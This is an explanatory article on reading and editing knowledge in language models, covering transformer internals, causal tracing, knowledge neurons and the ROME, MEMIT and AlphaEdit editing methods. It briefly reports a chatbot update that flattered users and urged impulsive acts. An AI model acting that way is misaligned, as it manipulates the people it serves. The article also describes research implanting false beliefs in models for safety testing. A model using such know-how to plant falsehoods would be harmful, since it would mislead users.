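# Transparent, editable models: can interpretability turn neural networks into stores of knowledge that people can read and change?

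## What would it mean to read and edit what a neural network knows?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically by comparing the network's outputs with the desired outputs over many examples and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The standard procedures are forms of gradient descent. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the examples are passages of text and the task is to predict what comes next. A well-trained model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Since the answer isn't in the prompt, it must be in the weights.

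Reading and editing what a neural network knows would mean finding where it stores a fact, understanding what is stored there and changing it. In interpretability, researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent. Knowledge editing alters a trained model so that it answers some question differently, without retraining it from scratch. If both worked well, people could consult and correct a network much as they do a reference work.

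### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that passes text through a stack of similar layers. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The tokens here are roughly "The", "capital", "of", "France" and "is". A large table of weights, the embedding matrix, supplies a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Each vector has a few hundred numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

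From then on the model keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only through what they take from it and add to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer does two things to the residual stream x:

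x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, repeats this pair 96 times.

Attention carries information from one token to another. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. A head scores how strongly one position should draw on each earlier position, and a separate pair of matrices determines what it copies. In the example, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last token, "is". The embedding of "is" has nothing to do with France, so any information about France that the model uses has to reach that position through attention heads.

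The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token separately, through a wide set of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Neuron j has a fixed input vector k_j and a fixed output vector v_j. The layer takes the dot product of the residual stream x′ and k_j, then applies a simple nonlinear function σ to get the neuron's activation, s_j = σ(x′ · k_j). It then adds s_j times v_j to the residual stream. Because each neuron responds to a certain pattern by contributing a certain vector, many researchers think of MLP layers as key-value memories. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, adopts this reading.

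After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A final step turns the scores into probabilities, and "Paris" has the highest.

The embedding matrix, the matrices in the attention heads, the vectors k_j and v_j and the unembedding are weights. They are the same for every prompt, so changing one affects every later run. The residual stream, the attention scores and the values s_j are activations, which exist only while the model processes one input, so changing one affects only that run. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can split the score for "Paris" into contributions from individual heads and neurons, to a first approximation.

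### The network as software

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compared interpretability research to reverse-engineering a compiled program, which is a string of machine instructions without the human-readable source code, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022). In his analogy, the weights correspond to the program, the network's architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the computer's memory, and a neuron or a direction in activation space to a variable.

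Nobody can understand a network by trying all its inputs, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the input. Programmers have the same problem with programs and solve it by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description. But a line such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are, so Olah considers finding the network's variables the central task, on which everything else depends. He also warned that the work should be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program, and that many neurons do not behave like tidy variables.

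*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, states a similar aim, which is to specify a network's computation completely, possibly as explicitly as pseudocode. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Olah with one of the first truly systematic attempts to understand the inner workings of neural networks.

*On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), by Eric Ho for Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, extends the comparison in Olah's note from reading networks to changing them. Ho argues that software engineers can understand, edit and debug what they build, while people who train networks mostly cannot. Ho wants "surgical edits" that fix a problem at its root, and a way to list what changed between two versions of a model, as programmers do with two versions of a file.

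A year later, the company's emphasis had shifted. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), by Thomas McGrath, rejects the idea of writing networks by hand. It proposes "intentional design," which shapes what the model learns from each example during training. Suppose the training text contains arithmetic written in a pirate's voice. Ordinary training teaches the model both the arithmetic and the voice. Goodfire would split the proposed weight change into labeled components, keep the arithmetic and discard the voice. Simply deleting the pirate directions from the change does not work, because the model learns the voice another way. McGrath reports that other algorithms succeed, though so far on fairly simple behaviors.

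The boldest version, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026), proposes that a capable language model should inspect another network's weights, reason about what they compute and rewrite them directly. Takehi, a researcher at MIT, described the idea as treating weights "like readable, editable code". *Like gene editing for neural networks* (Franzen, 2026) points out that this analogy is limited because an individual weight, unlike a named function in a program, need not have a clear meaning. The proposal also relies on a model to read the weights, whereas Olah wanted networks that people can understand. A network that only another network can read might be perfectly editable and still opaque to everyone responsible for it.

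### Addresses, entries and undo

An editable network could work like software or like a database. To compare the two, suppose Halden Shipping replaces its chief executive, Anna Berg, with Tomas Lind, and somebody has to update the record.

| | Database | Program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | The row "Halden", the column "chief executive" | A named variable, or a line in a file | No label; experiments have to find which weights matter |
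| Entry | One cell containing "Anna Berg" | One statement that assigns the name | A pattern across many weights, which also serve other purposes |
| Edit | Overwrite the cell | Change the line and run the program again | Add a computed change to one or more weight matrices |
| Undo | Roll back the transaction | Return to the earlier version | Restore a saved copy of the weights, or subtract the change |

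The network does worst on address and entry. Undoing an edit can be simple, since restoring a saved copy of the weights brings back the old model exactly. But this also discards every edit made since the copy was saved, and subtracting only one old edit may break newer ones.

*Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) compares language models with structured databases. It rates corrections and deletions as easy in a database and difficult in a language model, where adding a fact also has unpredictable side effects. It also notes that language models lack the record of sources that databases commonly keep. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (2023) adds that a language model will "guess" an answer even to a question on which it never learned anything, whereas a database with no row for Halden returns nothing. But a language model picks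 up its knowledge from plain text, so nobody has to fill in the rows.

### How to judge an edit

Suppose an engineer has changed some of the model's weights to make it name Lind. The edit must at least have *efficacy*, meaning that the model now answers "Tomas Lind" when asked "Who is the chief executive of Halden Shipping?" *Generalization* requires the same answer when the question is reworded, as in "Who runs Halden?" *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) tests generalization with plain rephrasings and with questions in the voice of a detective, a pirate or a philosopher.

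*Locality*, by contrast, requires an edit to preserve facts that don't depend on it, such as Halden's home port and the names of its competitors' chief executives. The most informative checks use facts close to the edited one, so Thede and colleagues pair each changed fact with a similar fact whose answer should stay the same.

An edit should also change the facts that depend on the edited one. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tests for these *ripple effects*. After the edit that makes Lind head of Halden, the model should treat Berg as a former chief executive and answer "Where was the head of Halden born?" with Lind's birthplace. This test is harder even to define than the others, because one changed fact rarely settles its own consequences. The edit doesn't specify, for example, whether Berg resigned or the board dismissed her. Slocum, Minder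 and colleagues (2025) face an extreme version of this problem in *Believe It or Not*, where they implant the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, which raises the question of whether the length of the year changes too. They address it by supplying several paragraphs that describe a world in which the claim holds, rather than a single sentence.

*Durability* means that earlier edits and the model's general competence should survive later edits, even thousands of them. Practical use would involve many edits. Thede and colleagues compared successive snapshots of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024 and extracted 506,035 question-answer pairs about facts that people had added or changed. The language models they tested failed on about 82% of these. By comparison, CounterFact, a widely used set of test edits, has about 20,000.

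The last consideration is *effort*, which includes finding the right weights as well as changing them. If each edit takes a specialist a week, editing is too slow to keep a model up to date on company appointments.

Few papers report results on most of these tests at once. *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* (Kim, 2026) does so for a small model with a separate layer for edits. After 10,000 edits in sequence, the model answered 99.9% of the edited questions and 97.4% of their paraphrases, left 98.2% of unrelated answers unchanged, and took 12 milliseconds per fact. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, changed by only 0.003%. These figures cover every test except ripple effects. Because they come from an attachment designed for editing, they are more useful as an example of a good score than as evidence about ordinary networks.

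### Facts, abilities and habits

A fact such as the name of a company's chief executive is the easiest kind of knowledge to edit, because it has a simple form (subject, relation, object) and can be checked with one question. Much of what people want to change in a model does not have this form. Long division, for example, is an ability, so there is no single answer to replace, and an edit has to be tested on a wide range of problems. Flattery is a habit, and Ho gives the example of the April 2025 ChatGPT update, after which the chatbot praised users extravagantly and urged them to act impulsively, whatever the subject of conversation.

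Zhang and colleagues group applications of interpretability in roughly this way, putting safety, bias and persona under alignment, and reasoning, languages and knowledge management under capability. The tests above do not all apply equally well to habits. An edit to a fact should change almost nothing else, but an edit to a habit should show up in nearly every conversation. "Locality" therefore has to mean something different for habits, perhaps that the model keeps its facts and skills while its manner changes.

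The categories also overlap in practice. The pirate text taught an ability and a habit together. Takehi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, edit a small model to make it better at mathematics, and the small model's score rose mostly because the edit removed its habit of repeating itself.

### The ordinary ways to change a model

Direct editing has to improve on methods that already partly work. The most thorough is *retraining*, which means correcting the documents and training the model again from the beginning. Nobody will retrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, to update one appointment in a shipping company.

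*Fine-tuning* continues training from the existing weights on a small set of new examples. Gradient descent determines which weights change, so the engineer does not need to know where the fact is stored. Slocum and colleagues compared fine-tuning with direct editing, using 24 false claims and Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. For fine-tuning, they generated 40,000 documents per claim, written as though the claim were true, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They made the direct edits with AlphaEdit, a leading method that calculates changes to selected weights. They checked whether the model used each claim in related tasks, defended it when challenged and represented it internally as it represents true statements.

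Fine-tuning did well on all three counts, except with claims that directly contradict basic knowledge. Direct editing did poorly on all three. That is a serious problem for anyone hoping for an editable store, although the comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage. The claims were whole narratives, which the researchers had to split into single-sentence edits. The method would be better suited to a single changed fact, such as a new chief executive.

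Fine-tuning also has drawbacks. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that models fine-tuned on one false fact lost much of their ability to tell real entities from invented ones.

*Prompting* leaves the weights alone and puts the fact in the text that the model receives: "Tomas Lind is now chief executive of Halden." This takes almost no work, and deleting the sentence undoes it. In the comparison by Slocum and colleagues, prompted models used the implanted claims in related tasks but often gave them up under pressure. Sutradhar and Roger similarly found that when Qwen3-8B, a small open model, went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. It used the fact as its own knowledge in only 9% of answers to simple questions, though training on ten thousand other false facts raised the figure to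 86%. They count naming the source as a failure because they want models that hold false beliefs for use in safety tests, but a reader who asks about Halden would probably be glad to know the source.

*Retrieval* automates prompting by searching a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adding them to the prompt. The editable store is then the collection, where each entry has a definite location. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (2024) describes a system in which a correction to one entry spreads through the rest of the knowledge base. Retrieval requires more computation for each answer and copes less well with questions that chain several facts together. Even so, Thede and colleagues found that at the scale of their half-million questions, either retrieval or repeated fine-tuning with averaging of model versions could outperform methods built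 specifically for editing.

Retrieval is the sensible way today to update a model with the name of a company's new chief executive. The case for direct editing is stronger when the aim is to remove information. A prompt or a document can override the old answer, but that answer remains in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the prompt or document.

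## How does a language model store and recall a fact?

To edit a model's weights so that it names a different chief executive for Halden, an engineer has to know which weights to change. Researchers looked first at the MLP layers, partly because they contain most of the weights. In a typical transformer whose residual stream has d dimensions, each layer has about 4d² weights for attention and 8d² for the MLP. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the MLP weights work as a memory, and much of the later research on editing starts from this proposal.

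### Keys and values

A key-value memory is a list of vector pairs, each made up of a key and a value. It compares an incoming vector with every key and returns the sum of the values, each weighted by how well its key matched. An MLP layer does almost the same thing, with each neuron's input weights as a key and its output weights as the matching value.

The first weight matrix of a feed-forward layer holds the keys, which check the residual stream for thousands of patterns at once. The second holds the values and adds the content associated with the patterns that are present. Purpose-built neural memories differ only in that they rescale the match scores to add up to 1.

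This resemblance doesn't show that people can interpret the keys and values. To find out, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys per layer, and picked ten keys at random from each layer. For each key, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of those passages. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in the sixth to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in the last to text about TV shows. Most patterns in the lower nine layers concerned wording, and patterns concerning meaning were more common in the layers above.

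The researchers read each value by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix and taking the top-scoring token. They then checked whether this token matched the next word in the passage that activated the corresponding key most strongly. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. From layer 11, the agreement rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but well above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing.

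The word "memory" overstates how closely this resembles a store of facts. "Text about TV shows" is a topic rather than a fact, and a key that matches three or four patterns is not an entry about one thing. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token for any single neuron, active or inactive, so looking up one value could not have revealed it.

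Researchers still use the key-value reading, though. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds on it and compares the MLP's own values with the output of sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split activations into readable parts. The autoencoders had only a small advantage in interpretability.

### Knowledge neurons

In 2022 Damai Dai and colleagues looked for neurons linked to particular facts in BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks in a sentence. For each neuron, they raised the activation in small steps from zero to its normal value and added up the effect of each step on the probability of the right answer. They called the neurons with the highest totals "knowledge neurons." Suppressing or amplifying these neurons changed the model's predictions, and in a few case studies they updated or deleted a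 fact by changing the weights attached to these neurons.

Later tests were less encouraging. Niu and colleagues ran the same procedure on grammatical patterns and found "knowledge neurons" for those too. Changing the neurons usually shifted the probabilities slightly without changing the model's answer. Chen and colleagues found that rewording a question about a fact could lead to different neurons. A fact in a database stays in the same cell however the query is worded, so the method probably isn't finding the one place where the model stores the fact.

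### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) damaged the model's information about the subject of a fact, then looked for places where repairing one activation would bring the answer back. This method, called causal tracing, runs the same prompt through the model in three ways. Their example is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle".

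1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally while the researchers record all its activations and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a spread three times that of the embeddings themselves. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean residual-stream vector at one token and one layer. All later computation proceeds from there without further interference.

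The *indirect effect* of that vector is the gain in probability from the corrupted run to the restored run. Repeating the restored run for each token and layer maps where restoring a vector raises that probability.

Meng and colleagues drew this map for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also worked well, as expected, because the model's prediction comes from there.

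The researchers then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs. They restored several neighboring layers together because any one layer contributes little, so the evidence points to a band of middle MLP layers rather than a single layer.

Meng and colleagues then tested whether recall depends on those MLPs. They restored a clean vector as before but froze the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state. Clean vectors in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead produced no such change. Apparently the early vectors identify the subject, but the middle MLPs have to process them before they can help produce the answer.

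Meng and colleagues inferred from this that the middle MLP layers take in a vector that encodes a subject and add the properties the model has learned about it, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They tested the idea by rewriting a single MLP layer with a rank-one edit. But they also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a fact equally well. If so, a successful edit to one layer shows that the layer can hold the fact, but gives little evidence of where the model originally stored it.

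### A pattern of neurons as an address

Meng and colleagues also define a key differently from Geva and colleagues, who treat each neuron as having its own key and value. Meng and colleagues treat the whole pattern of activations across a layer's neurons as the key, which the second weight matrix turns into a value. This difference matters for editing, as a small example shows.

Suppose that a layer stores only two subjects. France produces the activation pattern s_F and should retrieve the content c_F, while Japan produces s_J and should retrieve c_J. Both patterns have length 1. One matrix that stores the two pairs is

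W = c_F s_Fᵀ + c_J s_Jᵀ

When the model processes "France", the layer's output is

W s_F = c_F + (s_J · s_F) c_J

If the two patterns are at right angles, their dot product is zero and looking up France returns only France's content. If the dot product is 0.1, the lookup also returns a tenth of Japan's content. Both pairs are spread across the whole matrix, so no set of weights belongs to France alone, but the lookup works as long as the patterns are different enough. A real layer holds far more than two subjects, and the overlaps among them have to stay small enough for lookups to work.

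### Recall in stages

Causal tracing shows where information matters but not what the information is at each point. In 2023 Mor Geva and colleagues described recall as a sequence of steps. In the prompt "The official language of France is", the MLPs at "France" in the early and middle layers add many attributes of the country to that token's vector, such as its capital, language and continent. Information about the relation, "official language", passes to the last token. In the higher layers, attention heads at the last token extract the attribute that fits the relation from the vector at "France".

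In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024), Yao, Zhang and colleagues looked for the individual components involved in recalling a fact. They treated GPT-2 Medium as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, removed one connection at a time, and kept only the connections whose removal made the right answer noticeably less likely. For the France prompt, the remaining components included "mover heads", which carry information from the subject to the last token, and "relation heads", which attend to the words for the relation and promote tokens that suit it. The answer was usually present in the residual stream by the middle-to-late layers, and the remaining layers made it more probable.

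These circuits kept over 70% of the model's performance on the facts researchers had used to find them, with less than a tenth of its connections. Random circuits of the same size scored zero. But the results varied a lot by subject. The circuit for countries and their languages kept every answer, while the one for the colors inside fruits kept only 20%.

On new facts, the language circuit scored 75% and the whole model scored 16%. Yao and colleagues suggest that other components add noise. The gap could instead come from how they scored answers. They counted an answer as correct if it was among the top ten tokens, so a circuit that promotes names of languages in general would score well even if it stored little about any country.

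General promotion of this kind may be part of how recall normally works. In 2024 Chughtai and colleagues separated the contributions of different heads and MLPs and found several distinct mechanisms whose effects add up. For the France prompt, one set of components might raise the scores of words associated with France, such as "French", "Paris" and "Europe". Another set might raise the scores of languages, such as "French", "German" and "Spanish". Neither set singles out "French", but it gets the highest total score because it is the only word that both sets raise.

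Researchers are more certain that recall happens in several stages than they are about the order of those stages. Lv and colleagues, for example, give the MLPs a larger role late in the process, where they strengthen or weaken the attention heads' outputs and move the residual stream toward the answer. If this is right, later MLPs can counteract an edit made at the subject token.

### The same place in a different kind of model

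All these results could be a by-product of processing text from left to right. In an ordinary language model, each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the vector at "Space" has no access to "Needle". The full name first becomes available at the last subject token, which alone would make that token a natural place to look the subject up.

Masked diffusion models offer a way to check this. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. They use the text on both sides of each blank, so every token can draw on the whole name. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) ran causal tracing on two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and on two ordinary models of the same size and depth. All four had an early site at the last subject token, mostly in the early-to-middle MLP layers, and a late site at the answer, mostly in attention. Two other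 methods, one based on gradients and one on disabling MLPs, pointed to the same early site.

LLaDA is better evidence than Dream because its developers trained it from scratch. Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, the ordinary model that Park and Jo compared it with, so it may have inherited the location from Qwen2.5.

The peaks in the diffusion models were lower and more spread out than those in the left-to-right models, even when Park and Jo compared only facts about which the paired models were equally confident. Edits to the diffusion models worked best at the last subject token but were still effective at the first, which fits a model whose first token can already draw on the whole name. So left-to-right reading probably isn't why recall happens at the subject, though it may make recall more concentrated.

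### How many neurons does it take to break a fact?

Causal tracing works on whole vectors and layers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows program, examines single neurons. Earlier researchers had mostly studied what makes a neuron activate, but Shone and Dunlap studied what it adds to the residual stream when it does, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off.

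They read each neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which uses derivatives averaged over many tokens to translate a vector from the middle of the network into the concepts it represents. The lens makes mistakes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some tokens contribute very noisy derivatives that corrupt the average. They also report that discarding most of that noise makes the lens recover the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

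Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The model recalls a fact along several paths, and most of the neurons on them represent concepts related to the fact. One of their examples is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. It adds "John" when the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel or about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

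This neuron is readable, but it supplies a name, not a record of who wrote the Gospel. The model uses that name in at least two unrelated facts, so someone who disabled the neuron to weaken one could weaken the other. "Related to the fact" is also a fairly loose standard, because a reader who saw a list of neurons for "John", "Bible" and "author" would know which concepts the model was using but might not be able to predict its answer.

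### Local or distributed?

People who call facts local and people who call them distributed are often answering different questions. One question is whether someone can read the fact from a small part of the network. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not be using it. Sharma and Le studied how models handle demographic information and found that early layers represented it well, but its measurable influence on behavior came mostly in later layers.

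Causal tracing is the main evidence that a small part of the network *causes* the answer, though this evidence depends somewhat on the procedure. Meng and colleagues found their map robust to different kinds of noise, but later work on similar methods found that the choice of corruption method and recovery score can change which parts look important.

The layer that tracing identifies is not necessarily the best place to edit a fact. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues compared layers and found that the tracing score was almost no help in choosing where to overwrite a fact. The choice of layer itself predicted success far better. Park and Jo likewise found that the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced site, and they chose their layers by trying them out.

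This counts against the simplest version of locate-then-edit, in which tracing finds where a fact is stored and the edit overwrites it there. It counts less against the broader view that storage is local to certain layers and tokens, because tracing in quite different models keeps leading to the MLP layers at the subject's name, and edits there do work. The evidence doesn't support a more precise location within those layers. Even one MLP layer of GPT-2 XL has about 20 million weights, and a fact seems to be distributed within it across many neurons that also serve other facts.

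Replacing an answer is therefore easier than removing one. An edit can make the model name Tomas Lind as head of Halden by adding, at any of several layers, a contribution strong enough to outweigh the others. Making the model forget Anna Berg would require finding every path that still leads to her name.

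## How is one fact rewritten in the weights?

An engineer who wants a model to name Tomas Lind as head of Halden Shipping can treat one MLP layer as a memory and overwrite what it returns for Halden. Meng and colleagues, whose causal tracing pointed to the middle MLP layers, used this idea in their 2022 editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

ROME changes a single weight matrix, W, the second of the two in the chosen MLP layer. The key k is the layer's activation pattern at the last token of the subject's name, and the value v is the vector that W should map k to after the edit.

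### The smallest change that works

The edited matrix has to send k to v. Infinitely many matrices do this, so ROME picks the one that least disturbs the layer's outputs for other keys. Let k₁, k₂ and so on be the keys that arise in ordinary text, and let D be the change to the matrix. The problem is then to

minimize the average of ‖D kᵢ‖², subject to (W + D)k = v

Let C be the average of the matrices kᵢkᵢᵀ, which records the directions that ordinary keys tend to use. A Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for minimizing under a constraint, gives the condition

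DC = Λkᵀ

for some column vector Λ. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of C gives D = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The constraint says that Dk must equal v − Wk, and this fixes Λ. The edited matrix is therefore

W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Meng and colleagues derive the same formula by assuming that training has already made W the best least-squares fit to its stored pairs. They estimate C once for each layer from a sample of Wikipedia text.

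The column vector v − Wk is the correction, the output the engineer wants minus the layer's current output. The row vector determines how much of that correction each incoming key triggers. The key k triggers all of it, and another key k′ triggers the fraction (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

In an example with two neurons and two output numbers, let W and C both be the identity matrix, so W leaves every key unchanged. Let the edit send k = (1, 0) to v = (0, 1). The correction is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the row vector is (1, 0). Adding their product to W gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

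| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), at right angles to it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), partly overlapping | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit also adds 0.6 of the correction to the output for the overlapping key. The more another fact's key overlaps with the edited key, the more the edit damages that fact.

The matrix C can move this damage to other keys. Suppose that ordinary keys often use both numbers together, so that C has rows (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The row vector becomes (1, −0.75), and the edit no longer changes the output for (0.6, 0.8). But the output for (0, 1), which the edit previously left unchanged, becomes (0.75, 0.25). With only two dimensions, protecting one of these keys exposes the other. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which give it far more room to avoid such conflicts, but it also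 has far more facts to protect.

### Finding the key and the value

The information about Halden and chief executives enters the formula only through k and v. The key, k, is easy to find. The engineer runs short texts that end in "Halden Shipping" through the model, records the layer's activations at the last token and averages them. Meng and colleagues put 50 random openings of two to ten tokens before the name, because the activations depend somewhat on the preceding words.

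The value is harder to find, since nobody knows which vector means "run by Tomas Lind". Meng and colleagues search for one by gradient descent, without changing any weights. They substitute a trial vector for the layer's output at the last subject token, then adjust it until the model continues "The chief executive of Halden Shipping is" with "Tomas Lind". A penalty discourages changes in what the model predicts after "Halden Shipping is a", so that the model still describes Halden as a shipping company. Because the search selects the vector v only for its effect on the model's predictions, ROME can write an entry that nobody can read.

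The key also identifies only the subject. The prompt "Halden Shipping is based in" produces the same key, so the layer returns the new value there too. That value must therefore include everything else the layer used to supply about Halden. If it doesn't, the edit can change other facts about the company. *Precise Localization of Memories*, a 2025 conference submission, reports that after an edit that makes Los Angeles the next host of the Olympic Games, the model may also name Los Angeles as the previous host.

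Edits work in one direction only. If an engineer has edited the model to name Lind as head of Halden, the engineer needs another edit to make it complete "Tomas Lind is the chief executive of" with "Halden Shipping", because the subject of that sentence is Lind, whose key is different from Halden's.

### Thousands of facts at once

ROME handles one fact at a time, and a long run of ROME edits wrecks the model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced a successor called MEMIT that calculates many edits together. Let the columns of K be the new keys and the columns of V the outputs they should produce. With R = V − WK for the corrections, the change to one layer is

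D = RKᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The number λ, typically 15,000, sets how much the old associations count relative to the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT both aim to preserve old outputs while storing new ones. ROME must produce the new output exactly, whereas MEMIT balances the two aims by minimizing the total squared error. In the two-neuron example with λ = 1, MEMIT would move the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5).

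MEMIT also divides the work among several layers, because smaller changes tend to do less harm. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8:

1. For each fact, gradient descent finds the vector that the residual stream should hold at the last subject token after layer 8.
2. MEMIT changes layer 3 so that it supplies about a sixth of the missing difference for every fact in the batch.
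3. It runs the model again, because the change to layer 3 has altered the keys in the layers above.
4. Layer 4 then supplies a fifth of what is still missing, layer 5 a quarter, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

Ten thousand edits took 7.4 hours, or less than three seconds per fact.

### Directions that other facts leave free

MEMIT lets an engineer store new facts more firmly, but doing so disturbs the old ones more. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this trade-off by confining the change to directions that existing keys do not use.

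They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and look for directions along which those keys barely vary from zero. Technically, these are the eigenvectors of the matrix of summed key products whose eigenvalues are below 0.01. A projection matrix P keeps the part of any vector that lies in these directions and deletes the rest. AlphaEdit then uses DP in place of D, and chooses D to minimize

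‖(W + DP)K − V‖² + ‖DP‖² + ‖DPKₚ‖²

where the columns of Kₚ are the keys of earlier edits. The first term stores the new facts, the middle one keeps the change small, and the last protects the earlier edits. P doesn't depend on the facts being edited, so one calculation serves for all of them.

Suppose that each key has three numbers and that the third is zero in every protected key. To edit the key (0.6, 0, 0.8), AlphaEdit can make the correction depend only on the third number, multiplied by about 1.25 so that the correction applies at full strength (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). The correction is then zero for every protected key. But AlphaEdit could not edit the key (0.6, 0.8, 0), because its third number is also zero.

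Fang and colleagues prove that the projection leaves the preserved outputs unchanged. In practice the protection is partial, because the proof requires eigenvalues of exactly zero, which real layers rarely have, and applies only to the sampled keys.

### The CounterFact and zsRE scores

Two sets of test questions have dominated this research. One, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), began as a question-answering dataset. In the version Meng and colleagues used for ROME, each of 10,000 records contains a fact, a rewording of it and one unrelated fact. They considered the unrelated fact a weak test of whether an edit damages other knowledge, since it usually has nothing in common with the edited subject.

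CounterFact is meant to be a harder test. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false statement to insert, one that the model initially gives a low probability, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in a city other than Paris. Each record also has two rewordings and ten prompts about neighboring subjects that share the original answer, such as the Louvre, which is also in Paris. An edit passes the efficacy test if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. It passes the locality test if, for a neighboring subject, the old answer still has the higher probability. Neither test requires the model to produce either answer, and a model that chose between them at random would score 50%.

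The original scores are now mainly of historical interest. ROME was tested one edit at a time on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, both tiny by current standards. On zsRE, ROME got GPT-2 XL to give the new answer 99.8% of the time, while its score on unrelated facts stayed at 24.2%. The table shows CounterFact results, in percentages, from the papers that introduced ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

| Method and model | Edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Locality before editing |
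|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J | 1 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 83.0 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 10,000 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 83.5 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 83.5 |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 2,000 | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 89.5 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 2,000 | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 89.5 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2,000 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 89.5 |

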